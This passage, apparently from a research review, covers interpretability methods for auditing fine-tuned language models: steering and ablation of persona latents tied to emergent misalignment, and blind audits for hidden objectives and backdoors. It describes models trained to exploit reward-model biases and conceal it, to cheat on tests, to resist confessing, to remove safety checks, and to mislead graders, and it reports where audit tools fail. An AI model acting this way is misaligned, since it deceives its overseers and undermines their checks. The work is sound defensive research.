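Ablation removes the latent from the fine-tuned model while the model answers test prompts. If the activation is $a$, and latent $j$ fires with strength $z_j$ and adds the direction $d_j$, ablation makes the change

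$$a \to a - z_j d_j.$$

Subtracting the latent's contribution directly from the activation $a$ keeps the part of $a$ that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Running the model on the dictionary's reconstruction, minus the latent, would delete that part too, so either deletion could have changed the behaviour.

Steering adds the latent's direction to the base model's activations with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

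$$a \to a + \alpha d_j.$$

Let $r_B$ and $r_F$ be the shares of responses that show the behaviour in the base and fine-tuned models. Let $r_F^{-j}$ be the share after ablation in the fine-tuned model, and $r_B^{+j}$ the share after steering in the base model. Two ratios then measure necessity and sufficiency:

$$N_j = \frac{r_F - r_F^{-j}}{r_F - r_B}, \qquad S_j = \frac{r_B^{+j} - r_B}{r_F - r_B}.$$

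A latent is necessary if ablating it returns the fine-tuned model to the base model's rate of the behaviour ($N_j = 1$). It is sufficient if steering the base model with it reproduces the fine-tuned model's rate ($S_j = 1$). Suppose the behaviour appears in 0% of the base model's responses and 30% of the fine-tuned model's. If ablation lowers the fine-tuned model's rate to 12%, $N_j$ is 0.6. If steering raises the base model's rate to 9%, $S_j$ is 0.3.

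A latent can pass the test for sufficiency but fail the test for necessity if another latent can also produce the behaviour alone. The reverse can happen if the behaviour needs both latents.

The strength of the intervention also matters. If fine-tuning raised a latent's activity by 0.5 but steering changes the answers only at $\alpha = 20$, the test shows that the direction can affect the answers, but not that fine-tuning changed them through it. Many studies also replace ablation with negative steering, which subtracts a fixed amount of the direction even from tokens where the latent is inactive, so it can suppress a behaviour that the latent never caused.

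Both tests need controls, because any strong disturbance can change a model's answers. One control repeats the test with random latents of similar strength. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied how often a model under steering corrects itself partway through an answer. Removing 26 latents associated with self-correction lowered the rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random sets of 26 latents that fired about as often and as strongly gave a rate of 4.2%, so the drop was specific to the chosen latents.

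The other control uses latents that fine-tuning changed by a similar amount but that seem unrelated to the behaviour. If intervening on these latents affects the behaviour just as much, the size of the change may explain the result better than the latent's meaning.

### Persona latents in GPT-4o

The best-known use of these tests is in studying emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow narrow training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code or of bad advice in a single field. The copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

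The researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on the base version of GPT-4o and applied it unchanged to the chat model before and after fine-tuning, so they had nothing to match. They then narrowed down the latents in three steps:

1. They measured each latent's average activity on 44 test prompts and kept the 1,000 with the largest increases across nine misaligned models.
2. They steered the original chat model with each of these, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation, and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers.
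3. For each of the 40, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, chose the highest that left at most 10% of answers incoherent, and kept the ten strongest latents.

The strongest was latent 10, called the "toxic persona" latent. It fires on quotes from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell the model to play a character without restrictions. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it made the misaligned copies less harmful. The increase in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

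A further experiment suggests why training strengthens this latent. Steering the original model with latent 10 made it better at predicting the bad advice in every training set, but worse at predicting the good advice in almost all of them. So strengthening the latent is one way for training on bad advice to lower the loss. Tests of how steering changes the model's behaviour can't establish this link to fine-tuning on their own.

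The study provides good evidence that latent 10 contributes to the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the latent is strictly necessary or sufficient. Wang and colleagues used negative steering instead of ablation, and they chose steering strengths for their effect on the answers rather than to match the change fine-tuning had made to the latent. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, latent 10 was clearly more active but the misalignment score was still 0%, so a modest rise in its activity wasn't enough to cause harmful answers. Wang and colleagues see this rise as a possible early warning of misalignment.

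No single latent reproduced the mix of bad behaviours seen in any fine-tuned model. For instance, latent 10 increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm increased factual errors. Fine-tuning probably changed several latents that act together.

### Replications and mixed results

Vetter and colleagues repeated the experiment on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They picked 126 latents whose descriptions suggested a connection to harmful behaviour, and 25 of them (20%) produced misaligned answers when added to an aligned model. In Gemma 3 27B, a latent for a harmful jailbreak persona made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning, so steering was probably a much stronger intervention. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the most effective latent made 16% of answers misaligned, less than the 21% to 27% from fine-tuning.

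They also ran the control with equally changed latents on three of the models, drawing 50 random latents from the same top 200 and steering with each at several strengths. At the best strength, the random latents produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones. So steering with a random changed latent rarely produces the behaviour, but most of the chosen latents had little effect too.

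*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, an independent study by Arditi and Chen (2025), had already reported three of the four effective Llama latents and one of the five effective Qwen latents. This overlap is encouraging, but both teams used the same dictionaries, so it doesn't show that the latents would reappear in new dictionaries.

The latents that best produce misalignment aren't always the best at suppressing it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the strongest latent failed to re-align some of the misaligned models. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) found a similar asymmetry among latents that fine-tuning had weakened. Strengthening one of them, which fires where the assistant's reply begins, brought misaligned answers below 1% in every misaligned model. But weakening such latents in the original model often produced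 little misalignment. So restoring a latent can repair a model even if losing it wouldn't have been enough to cause the misalignment.

Raising a latent's activity through training may not be enough to cause misalignment either. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on web documents that strongly activated one of the effective latents, and the latent became more active in 21 of 23 cases. They also tested the models' behaviour for three of these latents. Human-written documents led to few misaligned answers, mostly from models that had become incoherent. Artificial questions and answers based on the same documents led to more, up to 10%. Misalignment thus depends on something besides the latent's activity, perhaps whether the model connects the content to its role as an assistant.

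A stricter test of necessity is to stop the latents from growing during training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, chose latents that could both produce and repair misalignment, then added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss whenever one of them rose above its level in the base model:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \lambda\sum_{j\in K}\mathrm{ReLU}\left(z_j^F - z_j^B\right)^2.$$

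The loss is averaged over tokens, and a mirror-image term covers latents that fine-tuning weakens. Across six kinds of bad training data, using this loss reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models learned the narrow task about 4% less well. Ustaomeroglu and Qu selected the latents on one set of prompts and measured the results on another, so the reduction doesn't just come from picking latents that happened to do well on the test prompts.

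With longer training, the misalignment came back, apparently through other latents or layers. The way training normally produces the misalignment seems to require the blocked latents, but the model can learn the behaviour without them.

Another concern is that ranking latents by how much they changed can miss important ones. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead estimate how much each latent contributes to a particular answer. Let $g$ be the gradient of the model's loss on that answer with respect to the activation $a$, and let $\bar a$ be the average activation over many prompts. The contribution of direction $d_j$ is approximately

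$$\delta_j = -(g\cdot d_j)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d_j\big).$$

If $g\cdot d_j = -0.3$ and $(a-\bar a)\cdot d_j = 2$, then $\delta_j = 0.6$. Resetting this component to its average would raise the loss by about 0.6 and make the answer less likely. The estimate takes little compute because the same gradient is used for all the latents, but it is inaccurate if the gradient changes much between $a$ and $\bar a$.

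Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged this score over 35 pairs of answers. Each pair contained one misaligned and one acceptable answer from the same model to the same prompt. The 100 latents whose average scores differed most between the misaligned and acceptable answers included more that could steer the behaviour than the 100 latents whose activity had changed most.

### Tool use and a single latent

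In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen 2.5 3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools in a fixed format. They used crosscoders with latents reserved for each model, and ranked the trained model's reserved latents by how much more they fired on tool-use text than on general text. At layer 13, multiplying the top-ranked latent's contribution by 32 raised the share of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts (95% confidence interval 48 to 82). Strengthening more of these latents at once did no better.

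The effect is large, but the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning put tool use into one latent. Shportko and colleagues strengthened the latent only in the model that had already learned to use tools. They didn't remove it from that model or add it to the base model, so they didn't test whether the latent is necessary or sufficient for tool use.

The researchers also ran no control with random latents. Latents reserved for the base model had no effect, but the crosscoder's design guarantees this because their directions in the trained model are zero. But a single shared latent raised correct calls by up to 32.5 points, and one from an ordinary crosscoder raised them by up to 47.5. The researchers picked the best strengths on the same 40 prompts and acknowledge that they haven't repeated the best results on new ones.

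The latent seems to detect the formatting around tool calls. In one published example, the unsteered model said the request was unclear and asked for details. The steered model made up a user request about splitting a list of numbers, then called a tool to carry it out. The scoring counted this as correct because it checks only whether the named tool is listed in the prompt. So the latent may control whether the model writes a tool call and have little to do with choosing the right tool.

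### MNEME and side effects

MNEME uses changed latents to predict which other abilities or behaviours fine-tuning has affected. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) train a BatchTopK crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of general text, without any of the fine-tuning data. They look for latents that became stronger or weaker, have a language model describe them, and sort the descriptions into subjects such as chemistry. They then compare these subjects with those in which the fine-tuned model's benchmark scores fell.

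The first tests of MNEME used three models that had undergone unlearning to remove knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. MNEME's predictions were 92% to 98% accurate, compared with 47% for random guesses. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on insecure code, accuracy was 92.2%, but MNEME found only 63% of the affected subjects.

The results for harmful behaviour are harder to interpret. On emergent misalignment, MNEME had 68.2% accuracy, 68.2% recall and 100% precision. These numbers are consistent only if every test case was a real side effect, so a method that flagged everything would have scored 100%. After fine-tuning on harmless instructions, which can also weaken a model's safety training, MNEME was 92.9% accurate. GPT-4o reached 94.1% by guessing from only the kind of fine-tuning. The paper's introduction gives different figures for these two cases, 50% and 85%, and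 doesn't explain why.

MNEME tests prediction, not causation, and Kassem and colleagues describe its results as correlational. A chemistry latent may weaken when chemistry scores fall without causing the drop. One could test this by strengthening the latent and checking whether the scores recover. In their abstract, Kassem and colleagues mention a related test, in which retraining on text that strongly activates the latents partly reversed the side effects, but they don't describe that experiment in the paper.

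### A changed behaviour or a changed goal?

Even a latent that is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour may provide no evidence about the model's goals. A goal is an outcome that a model tends to bring about by whatever means are available. A model with the goal of avoiding replacement might pursue it by flattering one overseer, hiding a mistake from another and doing excellent work for a third. By contrast, a model playing a villain sounds roughly the same in every situation, whether or not this achieves anything.

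A latent is evidence of a goal only if it steers the model's choices towards the same outcome in different kinds of situations, including some where that outcome requires behaviour that the latent's topic, tone or persona wouldn't produce. For example, one could test the toxic persona latent on a task where a polite and accurate answer best serves a malicious aim. The latent would probably fail this test, because it makes the model announce its wish to control people, which would make control harder to achieve.

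None of the results in this section meets that standard. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found that the same latent was the strongest at steering models towards both emergent misalignment and undue agreement with a user's beliefs. These behaviours seem quite different, but a change of tone could explain both, because the latent fires on emotional political commentary and makes the model's answers inflammatory.

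A latent's topic can be just as misleading. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem and colleagues also added to the base model the latent associated with the preference for cats. On general prompts, the model then talked more about animals of all kinds, including dogs and dolphins. The latent was clearly related to the training, but adding it didn't transfer the preference for cats. The tool-use latent seems even more superficial, since it responds to formatting.

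The closest case is a preliminary experiment by Wang and colleagues with a GPT-4o model that they had fine-tuned to cheat on coding tests. They found a latent that fires on conversations in which one character deceives another. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model more often claim results from tools it couldn't use, remove safety checks that stood in the way of a task, and make up answers about events it couldn't know about. These situations are fairly different, and removing a safety check is a choice with consequences, but a general tendency to act like a dishonest character would have the same effects without any further aim. A follow-up could vary which outcome a lie would serve and check whether the latent makes the model lie only when lying serves one particular outcome.

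### Where the search for a cause can fail

The change may be spread over many latents. Suppose 25% of a fine-tuned model's answers are misaligned and 20 latents contribute equally. Removing one would lower the rate to 23.75%. Vetter and colleagues graded 240 answers per test, which gives a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points at this rate, so they could not have detected such a drop. Detecting it reliably would take more than 9,000 answers with the latent intact and as many with it removed. A more practical approach is to remove groups of latents and compare the effect with that of removing random groups of the same size. Removing a group was also necessary in the "I HATE YOU" model.

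The change may also lie in the dictionary's reconstruction error, where no latent can reveal it. If both models use the same dictionary and $\epsilon$ is the part of the activation that it leaves out, the difference between them is

$$a^F - a^B = \sum_j (z_j^F - z_j^B)\,d_j + (\epsilon^F - \epsilon^B).$$

MNEME's crosscoders explain over 95% of the variance in activations, but a change that accounts for 1% of the variance could lie entirely in the unexplained part.

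In the tool-use study, replacing the trained model's activations with their reconstructions, without strengthening any latent, raised correct tool calls from 19% to 50% on average across 48 crosscoders. The part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct must therefore have been affecting the behaviour. The size of this reconstruction error barely predicted the improvement, with a correlation of only 0.08.

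Researchers can test for this by keeping the base model's latents, replacing only the error $\epsilon^B$ with $\epsilon^F$, and checking whether the new behaviour appears. Minder and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma 2 and found that the error mattered about as much as the latents over full responses. If a harmful behaviour transfers with the error, the auditor needs a better dictionary or a method that doesn't use one.

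Finally, fine-tuning may change how the model uses a feature and leave the feature itself alone. Suppose a latent adds 2 units of the same direction in both models, but the later layers multiply it by 0.1 in the base model and by 1 in the fine-tuned model. Its effect on the output grows from 0.2 to 2, although every comparison at this layer shows a perfect match. Let $G_B$ and $G_F$ stand for the later layers of the two models. The difference in output then has two parts:

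$$G_F(a^F) - G_B(a^B) = \big[G_F(a^F) - G_F(a^B)\big] + \big[G_F(a^B) - G_B(a^B)\big].$$

The first bracket measures the effect of the changed activations, and the second measures the effect of the changed later layers. To estimate the second, researchers can insert the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model at every token and run its later layers. If the harmful behaviour still appears, they need to look in those layers. Removing the same latent from both models also helps, as it did when Batra and colleagues compared spatial directions before and after instruction tuning. Attribution can find latents that matter even though they haven't changed, which an auditor who tests only new, lost or altered features would miss.

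## Using feature comparison in an audit of a post-trained model

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew which behaviour they were looking for, but an auditor usually doesn't. The auditor has to find out whether, during post-training (the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant), the model picked up anything its developers didn't intend or disclose.

No one seems to have published a blind audit that relied on matching features between checkpoints, though researchers have blind-tested related tools. Some other ways of comparing two models need far fewer resources and work well enough that an auditor should try them first.

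### Which checkpoints to get

An auditor needs the final model and at least one earlier checkpoint, preferably one from the end of each training stage. Post-training often starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, continues with training on preferences between answers, and ends with reinforcement learning. If the auditor has only the pretrained model and the final one, the comparison mixes the effects of every stage, including many harmless changes that would appear in any assistant.

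An auditing game illustrates why the starting point matters. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of this training. First, the model read synthetic documents about a made-up Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

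If an auditor compared only the checkpoints from before and after the second stage, a feature for the biases might look unchanged or only slightly more active, because both models would already contain information about the biases. To see the feature appear, the auditor would need a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the documents.

A harmless control model is also useful. For each backdoor it studied, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method based on weight differences ranked the trigger first or second in some of the backdoored models, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control. The ranking therefore showed that the model had learned to recognise a string, not that the string set off bad behaviour. Building this kind of control requires the training prompts, so an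 outside auditor may have to ask the developer for one.

### Cheaper comparisons to run first

Narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text, and one can interpret this shift without training a dictionary. Minder, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of general text through both models. At each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations:

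$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(a^F_{n,j} - a^B_{n,j}\right).$$

They translated this average into the words the model associates with it. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top words included "Culinary", and with the average added, the model responded to a request for a joke with text about a cake-baking method.

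The researchers then gave these results to an investigating agent based on GPT-5, without telling it anything about the fine-tuning. The agent could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 model organisms and scored at least 4 out of 5 for detail on 30%. An agent with 50 prompts but no activation differences identified the general subject for 39% and scored at least 4 for detail on 1%.

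*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses only the models' outputs. It compares logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token. At each position in a text, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then counts how often each token appears on the list. A thousand texts with 30 positions each are enough. On models with implanted false facts, the method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did, and an agent that saw the tokens described the fine-tuning more accurately.

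On an open copy of the auditing-game model, the most frequent tokens included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", and Kocher and colleagues link the list to at least a third of the 52 biases. But some of the links are clear only to someone who already knows the biases. For example, "math" corresponds to a habit of reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult, which an auditor could hardly guess from the token. The tokens also depended on the choice of text. Spanish text brought out words for colours, which relate to a bias about Spanish answers.

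At least one developer, Anthropic, has used a similar comparison before a release. Kocher and colleagues cite a section of its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference between two models' predictions while generating text so that rare behaviours appear more often.

Another option is to have a language model compare the two models' written answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 1,000 real user prompts, had a language model describe how each pair of answers differed, and grouped the descriptions into general claims. They compared this with a method that passes both sets of answers through a third model and looks for sparse autoencoder latents that fire more often on one set. The second method uses latents to analyse the text and does not examine the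 activations of the two models being compared.

Both methods showed that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. Only the language model reported that the Qwen model's answers had also become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Both methods also showed that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. The language model described this as presenting organised information, while the latents corresponded to the characters that draw table borders.

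Neither method found the hidden behaviour in a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is female. The assumption never appeared explicitly in the answers, so comparing them could not have revealed it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have exposed it.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* more directly compares methods based on weights, activations and outputs, using backdoored versions of one Qwen model. On ordinary backdoors, comparing output probabilities did as well as any other method. Translating weight differences into tokens was the most reliable method overall, with a word for the backdoor among the top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. No method withstood every attempt to hide a backdoor. The scoring required knowing the right word in advance, so these results measure how good the clues are rather than how often an auditor would identify the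 backdoor.

### What a feature comparison could add

These methods, which take less compute, mostly favour changes that appear often. Suppose fine-tuning adds a constant shift of length 0.5 to every activation and a feature that fires with strength 10 on one token in 10,000. The feature contributes only 0.001 to the average difference, or 1/500 of the shift. But if a dictionary has a latent for that feature, the latent's top examples will be the tokens where the feature fires.

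Features can also give more context than single words. An auditor who sees the word "Kotlin" would know to look at programming, but the bias concerns the use of nullable types in Kotlin code. The top examples of a good latent might show that directly. The auditor can also remove or strengthen a specific latent in the causal tests described in the previous section.

These advantages depend on the dictionary having learned the right latent, which is least likely for rare features. They are good reasons to do a feature comparison after comparisons that take less work, but researchers still need to test the method on models whose hidden behaviour the auditor doesn't know.

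### Blind audits with and without a base model

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the original auditing game found the hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that success in these earlier audits depended on access to the training data, and they mention no comparison with a base model. The game therefore doesn't show that comparing checkpoints helps people find a hidden objective.

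Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*). According to *When AI Snitches*, a summary by the software company Maxim AI, the agent identified the root cause in 10% to 13% of attempts, or 42% when it pooled the findings of several investigations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the agent could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data, but failed with one whose training text left out the synthetic documents. An outside auditor would usually have only the second kind of autoencoder.

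AuditBench tests more behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses.

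The table shows overall success rates for tools the agent could use in addition to ordinary chat. None of the tools compared the model with the original Llama. "Prefilling" means choosing the first words of the model's answer. In the scaffolded versions, a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded continuation of raw text | 58.0% |
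| Scaffolded generation of user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that use the model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, the internals tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by at least about 3.5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

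This is weak evidence against feature comparison. The agent saw latents from a public dictionary for the original Llama, at one layer, on 50 generic prompts. That dictionary has no latents for anything fine-tuning added. The agent also couldn't tell which latents fired just as strongly in the original model. Running both models on the same prompts and removing the latents whose activations hadn't changed would have shortened the list, though Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test this.

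Two of their examples suggest how much a shorter list might help. One group of models opposed AI regulation when discussing specific laws. For one such model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, which showed latents related to AI governance. Another group cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given tests. The autoencoder showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A comparison with the original model might have made those latents stand out more, though the agent would still have had to work out what they meant.

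*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at a 2026 conference, added a base model to this benchmark. Its weight-based method keeps only the dominant direction of the difference between the two models' weights, which isolates much of the implanted behaviour. This method did substantially better than earlier ones on models trained on documents, but barely improved on the baseline for models trained on example conversations. A second method, which amplifies differences between the models' logits, performed about as well. Comparing checkpoints can help in a blind audit, but so far the benefit has come from comparing weights and outputs rather than features, and it depends heavily on how the model learned the behaviour.

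### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder doesn't need a base model either. It consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone:

$$a \;\to\; \text{explanation} \;\to\; \hat a.$$

Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction of the activations. In the versions Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance.

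Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used this tool to investigate the model from the auditing game. Without access to the training data, the agent found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read explanations that described this as exploiting a known reward-model bias.

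A sparse autoencoder trained on generic text found individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but had no latent for the idea that connected them. The natural language version has an advantage here because it can combine concepts in a sentence instead of choosing from a fixed dictionary. The result depended on the layer. Autoencoders trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model found specific biases but nothing about reward models.

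Anthropic has also used the method in audits before release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote in it, as if the model had inferred that the user was a Russian speaker. This led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, explanations suggested that the model was thinking about how to mislead a grader.

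The explanations also contain many false details. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text, general themes were more often correct than specific names or quotations. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. Sparse latents can help with these because they are simple functions of the activation, which leaves less room for made-up details. In one case, the explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 had ignored a calculator's wrong result because it had already worked out the answer, and a separate analysis based on sparse latents supported this.

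Dictionaries also need less compute when there is a lot of text. The main stage of training an autoencoder for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, and each activation requires about 500 tokens of explanation. It therefore makes sense to use a dictionary to find the tokens where two checkpoints differ, then produce explanations only for those. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, so an auditor might be able to use one autoencoder for both checkpoints. They didn't study this carefully, though, and false details in the explanations could easily look like differences between the models.

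### Why model organisms may be too easy

Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately fine-tuned on a narrow subject. Minder, Slocum and colleagues warn that such training leaves unusually clear traces. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing "baking" all the time, even at the start of an unrelated text.

They tested this explanation by replacing the part of each fine-tuned model's activation along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's value. This made all three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the constant shift were a form of overfitting.

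They then mixed up to 80,000 ordinary web documents into the 40,000 training documents with false facts. Even 4,000 ordinary documents greatly reduced the traces. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for naming just the topic. Some models had also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the reduction. This was clearest for the small Llama model, whose traces dropped to the baseline with only 4,000 ordinary documents.

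Diff Mining did better than activation differences at every mixture of up to two ordinary documents for each document about the false facts. Comparing outputs may therefore depend less on a constant shift than comparing activations does, but this experiment used false facts about only one subject.

Minder, Slocum and colleagues detected little or no trace of ordinary chat training. They also compared some of their narrowly trained models with the original pretrained versions, so the difference included all the chat training as well. Their agent did about as well as before. The narrow subject had obscured the much broader training, which made the experiment easier but is unlikely to happen in a real audit.

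The same concern applies to crosscoders. Many of the models used to test Delta-Crosscoder had the same kinds of narrow training, and no one has repeated the test on models trained with heavily mixed data, so it's unclear how well the method would work on them. The crosscoder study of Gemma's ordinary chat training avoids this problem, but it didn't test whether someone could find an unknown harmful behaviour among the latents.

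AuditBench is somewhat more realistic in this respect. Half the example conversations used to train its models were ordinary chats, and the models that learned from conversations were harder to audit. When these models had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. An auditor who wants to test a feature comparison should probably start with these models rather than ones trained only on a single subject.

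### Ranking and confirming the changed features

After the comparisons that take less compute, an auditor can train a crosscoder or separate dictionaries on the most promising layers, with different seeds as a control, and rank the latents that changed. The simplest ranking is by the increase in average activity, but averages hide rare features here too, so it's worth separately ranking the latents by the increase in their strongest activations.

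The auditor can then use the harmless control to help filter out ordinary effects of fine-tuning. A latent that changed by about as much in the control should move down the list. If the earlier comparisons turned up suspicious answers, the auditor can also use attribution to find latents that contributed to them, whether or not those latents changed.

Latents can look suspicious even when the model is harmless, as in the control run for the "I HATE YOU" model. To check for this, an auditor could mix latents from the real comparison with latents from the control and have someone describe them all without knowing where each came from. If both groups look equally suspicious, the descriptions aren't evidence that the audited model is harmful.

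AuditBench suggests another reason for caution. Agents that read summaries from Petri tested the model about a third as often as agents that didn't, and about half of the agents that read the summaries pursued ideas from them, such as self-preservation. An investigator with a list of alarming latents could likewise test the model less and focus on ideas from the list. A second investigator could start without the list.

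The next step is to turn each promising latent into a prediction about behaviour and test it on new prompts. Kempf and colleagues define two useful measures for this. Let $n$ be the number of prompts, $m$ the number on which the predicted behaviour distinguishes the two models' answers, and $c$ the number on which the prediction picks the correct model:

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{m}.$$

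The prediction that the Qwen model would give harmful advice was 100% accurate but had a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 of 500 prompts. An auditor who combined the two numbers into one score might reject the prediction, although it was the most important finding. Causal tests can then show whether the latent contributes to the behaviour.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check that doesn't use features. It trains 3% to 25% of a model's parameters on a behaviour, which makes a hidden tendency towards that behaviour easier to see. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3 14B. It could independently support a suspicion based on a changed latent.

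### Tracing a change to its training stage and data

If the auditor has a checkpoint from each stage, repeating the comparison across them can show when a change appeared. Finding the training examples responsible is harder, but it gives the developer something to fix.

Ai2 (2026) describes how the interpretability company Goodfire audited Olmo 3 this way, a model whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. Preference training had improved the model's general abilities but made it more willing to answer harmful requests, for instance when a user presented them as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this to examples in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer didn't. The researchers then tested changes to the data to reduce the problem without losing the improvements.

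Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a method for predicting, before a full training run, which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen. For example, the method predicted that the data would make Olmo more willing to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change developers would be unlikely to test for. It also groups the examples responsible for these changes by concept, so that developers can change them during the same training run.

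In *Probe Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire also studied a harmful behaviour that arose naturally in OLMo 2. Comparing checkpoints from before and after preference training showed that the change happened during that stage. The researchers then ranked the training examples, removed the 30,000 highest-ranked or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, and repeated the training from the earlier checkpoint. This is a good design because it tests the suspected cause directly.

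Such tests can fail. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an OLMo 3 model on 25,000 example answers and picked behaviours that appeared during fine-tuning. They used several methods to score how much each example seemed to contribute to each behaviour, then removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again. This made surprisingly little difference to most of the behaviours, though refusing requests was an exception.

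Many examples may each contribute a little to such behaviours, so that a model still learns them after some of the examples are removed. In that case, comparing checkpoints could still identify the training stage that introduced the behaviours, even if no small set of examples is responsible. An auditor should therefore report the stage and the suspected examples as separate findings, with the evidence for each.

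### What to report when nothing turns up

A search that finds nothing is only as informative as its chance of success. Let $q$ be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden behaviour of a certain kind, and let $s$ be the probability that the audit would find it. If the audit never raises false alarms, the probability after a null result is

$$\frac{q(1-s)}{1-qs}.$$

Suppose $q$ is 10%. A null result lowers it only to 8.6% if the audit has the 15% success rate from the auditing game, to 4.5% if it has the 58% success rate of the best AuditBench tool, and to 1.1% if it finds 90% of such behaviours.

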